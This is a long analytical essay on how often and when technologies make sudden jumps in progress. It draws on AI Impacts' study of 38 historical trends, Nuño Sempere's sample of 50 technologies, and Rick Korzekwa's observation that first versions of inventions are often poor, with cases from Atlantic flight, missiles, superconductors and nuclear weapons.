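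Experts also recognised early that such a rocket was possible. In August 1945, a scientific advisory group to the US Army Air Forces, led by the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán, concluded that "a transoceanic rocket can be produced". The group reasoned from German wind-tunnel tests, ballistic calculations and experience with the V-2 rather than from a trend in rocket speeds.

However, a forecaster also had to predict which kind of missile would cross first. Von Kármán's group expected long-range missiles to have wings. One of its two proposals was a pilotless aircraft that would fly at twice the speed of sound, or at most about 1,300 knots. If this aircraft had crossed first, the jump would have been well short of 100 years. Gainor reports that air force leaders and engineers at first thought jet-powered missiles more promising than rockets for long distances, and that rockets began to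 get higher priority only by 1951. When research funds shrank, the air force cut its ballistic missile work and kept funding winged missiles. Someone who followed expert opinion in the late 1940s might have expected a much smaller jump.

The date was harder to predict. From the V-2 to the Soviet missile of 1956, range quadrupled in 12 years, or doubled every six. At that rate, missiles would have reached 8,000 km, the usual range of an intercontinental missile, in about 1972. Based on the last two missiles in the table, range was doubling every two years, which gives 1961. The R-7 entered service in 1959, so the estimate from the shorter trend was only two years late. But that trend rests on two points, and a forecaster would have had little reason to prefer it to the longer one.

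American forecasters did not have reliable versions of these data. *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs* (1955) reported that US analysts had had no firm intelligence on specific Soviet missiles a year earlier. In March 1957, five months before the R-7 flew, *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* described US intelligence on specific systems as still deficient.

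The date also depended on a second threshold, in the progress of bombs, which a graph of rocket speeds would not have shown. Gainor argues that the United States gave intercontinental missiles low priority before 1954 mainly because early atomic bombs had limited power and long-range missiles were technically difficult. One difficulty was accuracy. Hugh Dryden, a member of von Kármán's group, reported in 1945 that the V-2 could strike only within ten miles of a target 200 miles away. Thermonuclear bombs were far more powerful, which made accuracy less important, and they were becoming small enough for a missile to carry. In March 1954 the US Air Force decided to give the missile high priority.

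Forecasts of the first satellite suggest that knowledge of actual programmes was more useful for predicting timing. The satellite is a fair comparison because it needed a similarly powerful rocket, and the Soviet Union used the R-7 to launch it. In 1946, the research organisation RAND projected that the United States could launch a satellite in 1951 (Ryan and Keeley, *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, 2017). The first American satellite went up in 1958. In December 1955, US intelligence analysts who followed the Soviet programme estimated that the Soviet Union could launch a simple satellite by 1958. In March 1957, they estimated that it could do so before the end of the year, and Sputnik went up that October.

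Grace's argument is therefore sound as a conditional forecast that if a ballistic missile crossed the Atlantic before some faster aircraft did, the record had to jump by centuries' worth of progress. It is much less useful for predicting when that would happen, or whether a winged missile would cross first.

### Early in the record, late in the method

Both jumps came when a new method first entered the Atlantic record, so by that measure they came as early as possible. But the methods themselves were older. Powered flight was 16 years old in 1919, and the V-2 was in use 13 years before the R-7 flew.

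The two methods also differed in how much faster they later became. The record crossing speed for aircraft rose from 106 knots in 1919, on Alcock and Brown's flight, to 1,569 knots in 1974, when the SR-71, an American reconnaissance jet, made the crossing. On a logarithmic scale, Alcock and Brown's speed was only about a third of the way from the Wright Flyer's to the SR-71's. By contrast, AI Impacts believes that modern intercontinental missiles are not much faster than the earliest ones may have been.

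A threshold can produce a jump at any stage of a method's S-curve, even after its performance has levelled off. If the new method in the numerical example stopped improving in year 25 but could not enter the record until year 60, the jump would still be worth about 39 years. Grace leaves open how common such thresholds are, and these two cases can't tell us because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

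## Thirty-eight historical trends measured for jumps

The Atlantic flight and the missile are two of the ten large robust discontinuities that AI Impacts found in research between 2015 and 2020. The other eight help show whether big jumps usually come from new methods, and the trends without a jump give some idea of how rare big jumps are. But the collection is a poor guide to technology in general, because AI Impacts built it by looking for jumps.

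### How AI Impacts chose and measured its trends

AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. It then looked for historical data related to each suggestion it took up. If someone had proposed that fishing hooks became much stronger in 1997, for example, it might have collected data on the strength of hooks, their cost, or how many fish one hook could catch. It skipped measures too obscure to matter and left out many suggestions because it couldn't find data. This left 38 trends in 21 case studies, from ship size to deaths from syphilis.

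The researchers fitted either a straight line or an exponential to past progress, leaning towards an exponential in ambiguous cases. The choice of curve may explain some of the jumps. Grace found that ten trends looked linear at some stages and exponential at others, and all ten contained discontinuities. The 20 trends that kept one shape throughout were about half as likely to contain any.

Grace then judged which discontinuities were robust. If the earlier trend was short, sparse or noisy, an advance had to be further ahead of it to qualify. For example, in 1943 argon flashes, an extremely bright light source, put light intensity about 1,000 years ahead of its trend, but she did not count this as robust.

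Much of the data is unreliable. Grace had corrected so many errors that she expected more to remain. A change to one or two of the ten events would not have surprised her, but the list gaining or losing more than three would have. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) still has a January 2023 note about uncorrected errors, which AI Impacts thinks probably don't affect its conclusion that there was no jump.

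### How common the jumps were

AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, but only 14 of them were both large and robust:

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Separate events | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends affected, out of 38 | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 12 (32%) |

There are more discontinuities than events because one event can affect several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt counts three times, in three records of structure height that were identical until much later. The *Great Eastern* counts twice, for cargo capacity and weight, as does the Atlantic flight, for passengers and military payloads. This double counting does not explain the high share of trends affected, because nine of the 21 case studies, or 43%, contain at least one large robust discontinuity.

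On average, each trend had 0.001 large robust discontinuities per year, which implies roughly a 10% chance of one in a century. This average counts every trend equally, however many years it covers. Pooling the years of all the trends lowers the rate to around 0.0002 per year, because a few trends cover thousands of years with very little data. Forecasters should therefore not treat 0.001 as precise.

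In an average trend, large robust discontinuities made up 1.4% of new data points but 14% of total progress. In trends with at least one such discontinuity, they made up 38% of progress, so most of it still came in smaller steps.

AI Impacts describes its results as something like an upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. People suggested technologies because they had noticed something abrupt, and the researchers then chose measures that seemed likely to show it. A random sample would probably contain fewer jumps. But the bound is loose, because AI Impacts studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps at other times. Grace also reports that the group found many jumps where it wasn't particularly looking for them, which led her to think jumps were more common than she had believed.

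Discontinuities were more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends tracked something closer to a product's whole purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and none of them had a large discontinuity. A likely reason is that a builder can greatly improve one feature by sacrificing others. A jump in size or speed alone is therefore weak evidence that the technology as a whole has jumped. Features may also be easier to measure, which would make researchers more likely to detect jumps in them.

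### When the jumps came

Most of the discontinuities came after 1800, including nine of the ten large robust events. Grace suggests this might be because recent data are better or because technology has progressed faster since then. But jumps don't seem to have become steadily more common. Seven of the nine robust events since 1900, counting moderate ones, happened by 1960.

A jump that comes late in history can still come early in a technology's life, since a method invented in 1950 is still new in 1957. Grace listed how the chance of a jump changes with time, or with the speed of progress, as a question the study left open. So the study did not test the claim that jumps come early in an S-curve. Its methods also bias the evidence in both directions.

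The method is biased against finding early jumps. AI Impacts needed earlier data points for comparison, and usually a fairly long record for a robust discontinuity, so it left out first appearances, when a capability goes from nothing to something. For example, when physicists discovered in 1911 that mercury loses all electrical resistance below 4.2 kelvin (K), there were no earlier superconducting temperatures to compare it with. The discovery therefore isn't counted among the jumps in superconducting temperature, even though it was arguably the biggest advance in the field.

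The other bias creates false early jumps. AI Impacts calculates that two obscure cotton gins (machines that remove seeds from cotton), from 1747 and 1788, were each more than 1,000 years ahead of trend, while Eli Whitney's famous gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead. AI Impacts thinks the two earlier jumps could easily reflect ignorance of other early gins, which might have made the progress look gradual. Columbus's second voyage is a clearer example. It is 1,465 years ahead of trend in all three Atlantic speed records because AI Impacts had only two earlier crossings to compare it with.

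The robustness test removes many of these false jumps, but it makes the first bias worse. The full list of 88 discontinuities probably contains too many early ones and the list of robust ones probably contains too few, so neither list can show how often jumps come early in a technology's life.

### Jumps and changes in growth rate

Grace found at least one sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of these 15, a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Only 20 of the 38 trends had any discontinuity, so at most six of the 23 trends without a sharp change had one. Grace concludes that if the relationship is real, a jump makes further fast progress much more likely. She warns that this was a quick observation, not a careful measurement.

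Sharp changes in growth so often coincided with jumps partly because of how AI Impacts measured jumps. A record that starts growing much faster can soon be more than ten years ahead of its old trend even if its growth is smooth, as in the example of one method overtaking another. This effect would not explain jumps as large as the Pyramid of Djoser's.

Growth sped up after several of the jumps, but the faster progress did not always last. Light intensity had been rising by about half a percent a year before the argon flash, and it rose by an average of 90% a year over the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers. After the Pyramid of Djoser, which stood 62.5 metres tall, the height record rose to 146.5 metres within about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

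### The superconductor of 1987

From 1911 to 1985, researchers gradually raised the highest known superconducting temperature from about 4 K to less than 30 K. The one discontinuity in that period came in 1941, when niobium nitride reached 16 K, 14 years ahead of trend. In 1957, physicists developed BCS theory, the first successful theory of superconductivity, and took it to mean that no material could superconduct above about 30 K.

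In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who had turned from metal alloys to oxides containing copper, found a ceramic that superconducted at about that limit. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives its temperature as 35 K, 26 years ahead of trend. Grace did not consider this jump robust, because earlier progress had been uneven. The discovery surprised theorists more than it surprised anyone extrapolating the record.

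The large jump came a year later, when a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 K. The record had been rising by an average of 0.41 K a year, so the gain of 58 K equaled about 141 years of progress. Subtracting the year that had passed gives a discontinuity of 140 years. Another copper oxide reached 105 K later in 1987, ten years ahead of trend, and by 1988 the record was around 125 K.

AI Impacts puts the new rate of progress at 5.7 K a year, or 14 times the old one. This is an average from 1986 to 2015, when its data end, and progress slowed quickly within that period. The data include hydrogen sulphide, which superconducts at a high temperature only under enormous pressure. At normal pressure, the record reached 133 K in 1993 and stayed there for about three decades, according to Sabine's Newsletter, a science newsletter, until researchers in Texas reached 151 K. The record rose by about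 14 K a year from 1986 to 1993. Since then the rise has averaged about half a kelvin a year, close to the rate before 1986.

This case supports the claim that jumps come early if the curve covers only copper oxides. The temperature record at normal pressure has risen by about 116 K since the first copper oxide superconductor, and roughly 90 K of that came in the first two years. But on the curve for all superconductors, the jump came 76 years after the start. A forecaster in 1985 would also have had little reason to expect it, since both the trend and the accepted theory suggested that progress would stay slow.

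### New and mature methods

The superconductor was the second material of a new class to be added to a long-running record. AI Impacts did not sort its ten events by how new the method was, so the last column below is an interpretation of its case histories.

| Event | Record | Jump in years | Method in that record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Structure height | About 9,000 | New: first giant pyramid |
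| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Mature: ships |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | New: first cable |
| Second working Atlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | New: second cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Mature: artillery |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Atlantic crossing speed | 351 | New: first non-stop flight |
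| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | 132 | Mature: suspension bridges |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New: first nuclear weapons |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Atlantic delivery speed | About 500 | New: first intercontinental missile |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New: second of its class |

On this reading, seven of the ten jumps, including the five largest, came from the first or second use of a new method. The other three came from mature methods.

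The first Atlantic cable is the clearest case of a new method, but the result depends heavily on the measure. AI Impacts chose a message of 140 characters, somewhat arbitrarily. The cable was so slow that Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours. Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. US President Buchanan's 149-word reply took ten hours, according to Conversable Economist's *When information flows became fast the trans atlantic telegraph* (2018). At that speed, a ship would have been faster only for a message of over 3,000 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* adds that an Atlantic record is more likely to jump than a record of message speed in general, because the Atlantic record excludes technologies that worked only on land.

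The second cable was arguably the greater improvement. For a 140-character message, the first cable raised the average speed from about 14 knots to about 455, and the second raised it to about 35,000. The second jump is smaller when measured in years of progress at the previous rate, but only because the trend by then included the first. A second cable may no longer count as a new method, but it is hard to call the method mature when the first cable had failed after only 400 messages. Lack of support, rather than technical problems, caused most of the eight-year gap between the cables. Cyrus Field, the businessman who led all five attempts to lay a cable, had to keep raising money and forming new companies.

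The Pyramid of Djoser is less certain. People had built tall stone structures before, such as the Tower of Jericho, so one could call the pyramid a much larger version of an old method. The earlier record is also very thin. On a timeline from the World Economic Forum (2019), the next significant structure after the Tower of Jericho is the Anu Ziggurat in Sumer, nearly 4,000 years later. Grace was unsure whether to count the ziggurat as 13 metres tall or to include the temple on top, which looks about as tall again. Counting it as 26 metres would cut the pyramid's jump to under 2,000 years. That would still be enormous, which supports the view in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* that the largest early jumps probably don't depend on exactly which older records survive.

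The *Great Eastern* is the hardest of the mature methods to classify. Ships were thousands of years old when it was built, but it was one of the first with an iron hull, and wooden ships were already close to the largest size that wood could support. One could therefore count it as an early iron ship instead of a late ship. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019), it was about six times larger by volume than any other ship. AI Impacts lacked long-term data on all ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the largest Royal Navy warships. This seems reasonable, because the largest ship in the world three years earlier was only slightly bigger than the largest warship.

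Nuño Sempere made this connection in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, which places the *Great Eastern* at the transition from wooden to metal ships. He estimated the jump at 41 years, the time until someone built a longer ship. AI Impacts' figure of about 400 years is the time the old exponential trend would have taken to reach the same size. The figures differ because ships later grew much faster than the old trend. Sempere also warns that people told him about the ship because it was surprising, so it is weak evidence of how common such jumps are. The ship was a commercial failure, and its owners never filled its holds.

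The George Washington Bridge in New York had a span of about 3,500 feet, almost twice the previous record. It was a suspension bridge, like many before it, but its engineer, Othmar Ammann, relied on an unconfirmed theory that a long deck needs less stiffening because its own weight keeps it steady. The bridge's span was about 350 times the thickness of its deck, compared with about 60 times for most long suspension bridges. This could count as a new method too, although such a loose definition of "new" would also cover much of ordinary engineering.

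The Paris Gun was a mature method by almost any definition. The German army used it in 1918 to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells rose to about 42,300 metres. The figure of 227 years relies on a previous altitude record of about 17,000 metres in 1914. Grace gives the previous record as around one mile, which can't be right because AI Impacts' own list has a balloon at 7,280 metres in 1804. The gun carried a small payload and was only accurate enough to hit a city, but that was sufficient for its purpose of frightening Parisians. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building. If so, the jump reflects a change in what the army wanted more than an advance in engineering.

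The count of seven therefore depends on what counts as a new method. If only the first use of something different in kind qualifies, the count falls to four: the telegraph, the Atlantic flight, nuclear weapons and the missile. A broader definition that includes iron ships and thin bridge decks raises it from seven to nine. The classification also risks being circular, because a large jump makes people look for something new to explain it. A fair test would classify methods as new or mature before anyone had measured how much they improved the record.

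The ten events are also less independent than they look. Four come from records of speed across the Atlantic, where a technology has to cover the whole distance before its speed counts. Such a threshold makes a new method more likely to enter with a jump, as the flight and the missile show.

Sempere's data on the time needed to travel around the world offer a partial check, although this record has a similar threshold. He found four discontinuities. The first, in 1586, came when later explorers followed the first two expeditions, without a new method. The others came with switches to liners and trains in 1870, to aircraft in 1931, and to a spacecraft in 1961. Their sizes depend heavily on whether one measures time or its logarithm. The 1931 jump, in which he has the most confidence, was worth 11 years of progress using time and about 40 using its logarithm, while the 1961 jump was worth only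 one year using time and about 27 using its logarithm. Changes of method mattered here too, but the jumps were moderate where the data were good.

Most new methods might not cause jumps, even if they are behind most of the jumps that happen. AI Impacts' collection includes several that didn't. Optical fibre replaced copper in Atlantic cables in the 1980s without a discontinuity in total bandwidth. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in labelling images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Penicillin caused no jump in the decline of US deaths from syphilis. It doesn't seem to have been much more effective than the previous drug for patients who took it, though it was far less unpleasant to take.

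## Fifty technologies and the record of first versions

In 2020, Nuño Sempere tried to estimate how common jumps are among technologies in general. He took 50 technologies, ranging from aviation and aluminium to roller coasters and condoms, from Wikipedia's articles on the history of technology, which, unlike AI Impacts' collection, were not compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the 32 actual or possible discontinuities "big", or 24% of the sample.

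### How Sempere judged the sample

For most technologies, Sempere read the Wikipedia article and judged for himself whether there had been a big discontinuity. He didn't require progress to be measurable, so he could include technologies with no earlier record to compare them with, such as the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a technique for copying DNA. But this also meant that "big" was not defined in years of progress. Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many of them, and he suggested pooling many people's judgements.

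Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, published his notes on each technology, including whether the jump came at its beginning. The entries add up as follows:

| Size of jump | Had a jump | Might have had a jump | Jump at the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Small | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 5 |

Only 5 of the 32 jumps (16%) came at the beginning of the technology. These were in the bicycle, multitrack sound recording, nuclear technology, spaceflight and PCR. The last three were big jumps, and they make up a quarter of all the big jumps.

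The notes also show how rough these judgements are. Sempere decided that chromatography and bladed weapons probably had no jump, but admitted that he knew little about either. He thought oscilloscopes probably had none either, but added that any of their many advances in the last century could have been a jump. Perpetual motion machines count as a technology without a jump because none has ever worked. Some entries overlap, so the 12 big jumps are not 12 independent events. Rockets and spaceflight are separate entries, for example, and one of radio's two jumps came from transistors, which also have their own entry.

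Sempere guessed that closer study would find a third of the 12 big jumps to be large and robust in AI Impacts' sense, or 4 of the 50 technologies (8%). An AI Impacts researcher compared this guess with the group's own investigations of seven of the 12, which had found large robust discontinuities in three. At that rate, about five of the 12 would qualify, or 10% of the sample. Seven cases are too few to distinguish this estimate from Sempere's.

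The researcher also pointed out that some entries are much broader than others. Robotics, for example, covers many technologies, and at least one of them is likely to have had a jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere sorted the entries into broad and narrow groups and found big jumps equally common in both, at 24%. Medium jumps were more common in the broad group, at 29% compared with 10%. Broad entries therefore don't seem to have inflated the number of big jumps, though the percentages imply only about 5 big jumps in the broad group and 7 in the narrow one.

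### How long the big jumps took to arrive

Sempere calculated 11 waiting times from the start of a technology to its first big discontinuity: 13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163 years. The mean is 88 years and the median is 92. These figures cover only technologies that began in 1750 or later, and they exclude printing. His list doesn't show which wait belongs to which technology, so the table below matches them using the start dates in his database and the usual dates of the inventions.

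| Technology | Start in the database | Wait in years | Source of the jump | At the beginning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR | 1971 | 13 | The technique itself | Yes |
| Nuclear technology | 1914 | 31 | The first atomic bomb | Yes |
| Transistor | 1925 | 32 | The MOSFET, a type suited to microchips | No |
| Radar | 1887 | 47 | Rapid military development | No |
| Radio | 1892 | 65 | Transistors in place of vacuum tubes | No |
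| Spaceflight | 1865 | 92 | The start of the space race | Yes |
| Petroleum | 2000 BC | 100, from 1750 | Rapid growth from about 1850 | No |
| Aluminium | 500 BC | 136, from 1750 | Cheap refining processes | No |
| Rockets | 969 | 138, from 1750 | More efficient nozzles | No |
| Aviation | 630 BC | 152, from 1750 | The Wright brothers | No |
| Automobile | 1672 | 163, from 1750 | Ford's mass production | No |
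| Printing | 1000 BC | Left out | Gutenberg's press | No |

The five longest waits all belong to technologies that Sempere counted from 1750, which he chose as the start of the Industrial Revolution. They average 138 years, while the other six average 47. Starting from 1800 instead would lower the overall mean from 88 years to 65. The wait for petroleum is 3,850 years if counted from its ancient use as asphalt. Using the original start dates and including printing raises the mean to 1,055 years.

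The more recent start dates are also debatable, because some seem to mark an idea rather than a device. Jules Verne published a novel about a shot to the Moon in 1865, and H. G. Wells published one about atomic bombs in 1914. If nuclear technology began with the discovery of fission in 1938, the wait was 7 years instead of 31.

The date of the jump can be just as uncertain. Radio's 65-year wait is measured to the late 1950s, when transistors made sets much cheaper. But Sempere also suggested a jump in the 1890s, when Guglielmo Marconi saw that radio waves could be used for communication, which would cut the wait to a few years. For cryptography, Sempere placed a medium jump at the one-time pad, a cipher from the early twentieth century. A reader preferred 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that others can monitor.

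The same problem affects the count of jumps at the beginning. Nuclear technology and spaceflight qualify despite waits of 31 and 92 years, so for them "beginning" must mean the first working version. The Wright brothers built the first successful powered aeroplane, but aviation does not qualify because its history in the database goes back to 630 BC. Treating aviation like spaceflight would raise the count from 3 of the 12 big jumps to 4. One could also add Marconi's radio and, because its 47-year wait ended around 1934, just as usable sets were appearing, radar. That would make 6, so the share of big jumps that came at the beginning could be between a quarter and a half.

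Sempere used the mean wait to estimate a yearly chance of about 1% for a technology that has a big jump at some point. Multiplying this by his rough 10% chance of a large robust jump gives about 0.1% a year for any technology. This equals AI Impacts' average rate, but both figures are too rough for the agreement to mean much.

The yearly chance of a jump may also not be constant. Sempere wondered whether there is a minimum wait after an invention, or whether the odds differ in the inventor's own generation. If the chance were constant, about three of the 11 jumps should have come within 30 years of the start, but only one did. A shortfall at least that large would happen by luck about one time in eight, so the data are compatible with a constant chance. The data don't show jumps clustering in the earliest years, although measuring waits from the first idea makes very short ones unlikely.

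### Objections to Sempere's list

A critic who reviewed the 12 big jumps agreed that nuclear weapons and spaceflight were discontinuities, and thought that printing, aluminium and rockets probably were. He doubted petroleum, because he would expect the use of a fuel to rise rapidly whenever it replaced a worse one. He would have found a jump in people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances more convincing. He also thought radar was an ordinary case of more effort producing more progress.

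The transistor is the weakest of the 12 examples, and Sempere rated it only as a "maybe". The MOSFET was at first slower and less reliable than earlier transistors, and its size advantage took decades to develop. Another reader noted that the cost of computing fell at nearly the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

The critic described aviation, nuclear weapons, spaceflight and PCR as changes "from zero to one", in which something impossible became possible. These are also the four big jumps that come at the beginning if we treat aviation like spaceflight. Such changes are early almost by definition. Their importance depends on how useful the new ability is, and the critic noted that the Wright Flyer had little effect on anything people cared about.

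Printing shows how Sempere's method differs from AI Impacts'. Sempere thought it absurd that AI Impacts did not count the fall in book prices after Gutenberg as a large robust discontinuity. Grace reports that prices fell sharply, but had apparently fallen about as much shortly before, when paper replaced parchment. The data are also too poor for a firm conclusion. So Sempere may be right that the robustness test excludes real jumps, but his method offers no way to check whether printing was one.

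Sempere's explanation of the printing jump is less convincing. He suggested that China had developed printing for a script with thousands of characters, so the technique became far more productive when printers applied it to the Latin alphabet. A reader replied that Europeans almost certainly developed printing independently, that Gutenberg's main innovation was a way to mass-produce metal type, and that water-powered mills had already made paper cheap. Sempere later marked his explanation as probably wrong.

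Another reader objected to the whole exercise. He argued that with enough hindsight and enough variables, one can find a smooth curve behind almost anything, including the Industrial Revolution. A few specialists may have watched a number rise for years without understanding where it would lead, but this didn't help anyone else prepare. He proposed asking whether the effects were abrupt for other large groups and for how they make decisions. For the Aztecs, for example, progress in large ships was abrupt, even if it had been continuous in European shipyards.

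Sempere replied that he had not explained jumps away like this. Radar improved over several wartime versions, but he still counted it as a discontinuity because progress was so fast. It also met the reader's own test, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies deployed it. Sempere added that if he had smoothed over some jumps, the 24% figure would be too low.

This reply defends his count but doesn't settle which perspective matters. A measure based on past records shows whether someone who followed the field could have seen an advance coming, but not whether everyone else had time to react. Someone in the horse trade could have ignored poor motor vehicles for decades and then lost the business quickly, even if no measure of the vehicles' performance had jumped.

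### Poor first versions and faster progress

Rick Korzekwa's comparison of major inventions helps explain why a new technology may at first bring no large improvement and get little notice from outsiders. He proposed four patterns: the first version is usually poor, progress speeds up after it, progress was often already speeding up before it, and experts disagree until the end about what will work. He drew his cases mostly from candidates for AI Impacts' study and did not test the patterns statistically.

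The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. Alcock and Brown flew across the Atlantic in 1919 by the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. Korzekwa thinks such results are common because inventors who want to be first improve whatever the task requires and sacrifice everything else. Someone converting a bomber to cross an ocean needs range but not the ability to carry bombs. A practical version has to meet many more requirements at once, and it is easier to design after learning from a crude one.

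Theodore Maiman, for example, built the first laser in 1960 with a design that few of his rivals had expected to work. The rivals were pursuing designs that had more obvious practical value but were much harder to get right. Maiman's laser did not produce a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. But within 18 months doctors had used a laser in successful eye surgery, and laser rangefinders followed a few years later.

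By Korzekwa's figures, the highest available intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the laser's invention, it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. Fifteen years at that pace is 30 doublings, or roughly a billionfold increase.

Yet the jump in this record came from the argon flash, 17 years before the laser. Its size, measured in years of earlier progress, depends greatly on the period used for the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* (2020) uses the average since 424 BC, about 0.4% a year, at which a 54-fold increase takes 1,000 years. At the average for 1800 to 1945, a doubling every ten years, the same increase would take less than 60 years. That second figure understates the surprise because the average includes the flash itself, but faster progress just before an invention can still make the jump smaller.

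When Korzekwa and his colleagues looked into a famous invention, they often found lesser-known earlier advances that greatly reduced the calculated jump or eliminated it. For example, electrical discharge lamps and the argon flash came before the laser. Korzekwa suggests that the same demand may drive both the famous invention and its predecessors, or that researchers try many new approaches once an old one stops improving. Another explanation he offers is that progress was speeding up in many fields between 1700 and 1950, so almost any invention of that period followed unusually fast progress.

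Penicillin had a similar history. Alexander Fleming, who discovered it, thought it suited only surface infections. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it as an injection, but their first apparatus did not purify enough of it to save their first patient. Korzekwa attributes a ten-year delay in its development largely to doubts and misunderstandings about its chemistry and medical value.

Treatment of bacterial infections had already improved a great deal by the time doctors could prescribe penicillin. For syphilis, one of penicillin's main uses, doctors already had an effective drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet". They had still relied on mercury not long before that drug appeared. Grace adds that US syphilis deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Penicillin was therefore a major invention that had a poor first version and followed rapid progress, but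 it produced no measured jump.

The claim that progress speeds up after an invention has more support in some fields than in others. Wind-powered ships took about 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic. Steamships took about 50 years to double theirs, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40. Telecommunications performance doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards. But Korzekwa notes that a single curve with a steadily rising growth rate also fits the telecommunications record, so fibre optics may have changed little.

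Computer hardware is the clearest counterexample. Its performance has followed a remarkably smooth trend through major changes in the underlying technology. For example, the cost of computing stayed on trend when the MOSFET arrived. Korzekwa attributes short bursts of progress to the learning curve and to the many easy improvements still to be made after a first version. He is less sure that this can explain growth that stays fast for a century, as with steamships.

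A reader objected that Korzekwa's cases are biased because most of them came from a search for discontinuities. Korzekwa basically agreed, but pointed out that some of them, including penicillin, had turned out not to be discontinuities. His best-supported pattern is that first versions are often poor. If poor first versions are as common as he thinks, a technology will often start low on its performance curve, even when it sets a record on one narrow measure.

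### Why the first atomic bomb was useful

Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the first version was much more powerful than earlier explosives. Progress afterwards was also fast. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945, the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful.

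Earlier explosives took about 1,000 years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power, or roughly 500 years per doubling. The jump to nuclear weapons, from 2 to 4,500 times the power of TNT, is about 11 doublings. At the earlier rate it would have taken some 5,600 years, which is broadly in line with AI Impacts' estimate of about 7,000. But the jump depends on measuring power by weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, although the evidence on cost is weak.

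Grace lists four features that might explain the jump. The bomb used a newly discovered energy source, which stores far more energy per unit of mass than chemical bonds do. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build it, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives. By the time scientists realised that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. And a chain reaction dies out if there is less than a critical mass of material.

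Korzekwa emphasises that the scientists had to produce a usable weapon quickly and in secret, from extremely scarce materials. They therefore solved many practical problems before they tested the basic principle in an explosion. He argues that with more time and material, they would probably have built at least one device that was useless as a weapon.

A critic of this account replied that physics explains the suddenness better. The hardest part was obtaining enough uranium or plutonium, and because a bomb needs a critical mass, a much smaller test bomb was neither practical nor desirable. Making nuclear weapons weak enough to compare with conventional ones later took a great deal of research.

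Korzekwa answered that an impractical device would have been too large and heavy, not too weak. The simplest type of plutonium bomb, which fires one piece of material into another like a gun, would have been too long to fit in an aircraft. This was partly why the scientists developed a more complicated design. But the critic pointed out that Little Boy, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, used the simple gun design. It was the crude, inefficient prototype Korzekwa had in mind, and it was still far more powerful than any conventional bomb.

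Korzekwa called this a fair point, but noted that Little Boy contained about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, so nobody could afford to learn from repeated failures. He compared the bomb with the laser, which had at least as large a physical advantage over other light sources as the bomb had over other explosives. The first laser was still of little use, because Maiman could try again cheaply and didn't need it to be useful.

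The comparison supports Korzekwa on one point, because the first laser had a large physical advantage but was not useful. But the critic is right about the size of the bomb's jump. People could predict how much energy fission would release from measurements of atomic masses, but not from the trend in conventional explosives. The two explanations also overlap. Trials were expensive partly because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of a scarce material, which made it physically impossible to start small. This suggests that a first version is most likely to be useful when the technology has a large physical advantage and trials are too expensive to repeat.

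### Why the two counts of early jumps differ

Seven of AI Impacts' ten large robust events came from the first or second use of a new method, while Sempere places only three of his 12 big jumps at the beginning of a technology. Both counts can be right because they measure age from different points. Sempere's column starts from the birth of a whole technology, such as printing or aviation, and the count of seven starts from the first use of a new method on a measure where older methods had set the record.

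Aluminium's history in the database begins in 500 BC, more than 2,300 years before its jump in the 1880s. But the jump came with new refining processes, so it was at the very start of their curve. Gutenberg's press came late in the history of printing, but at the beginning of printing with mass-produced metal type in Europe. Nuclear weapons count as early by either standard, because the technology and its first record arrived together.

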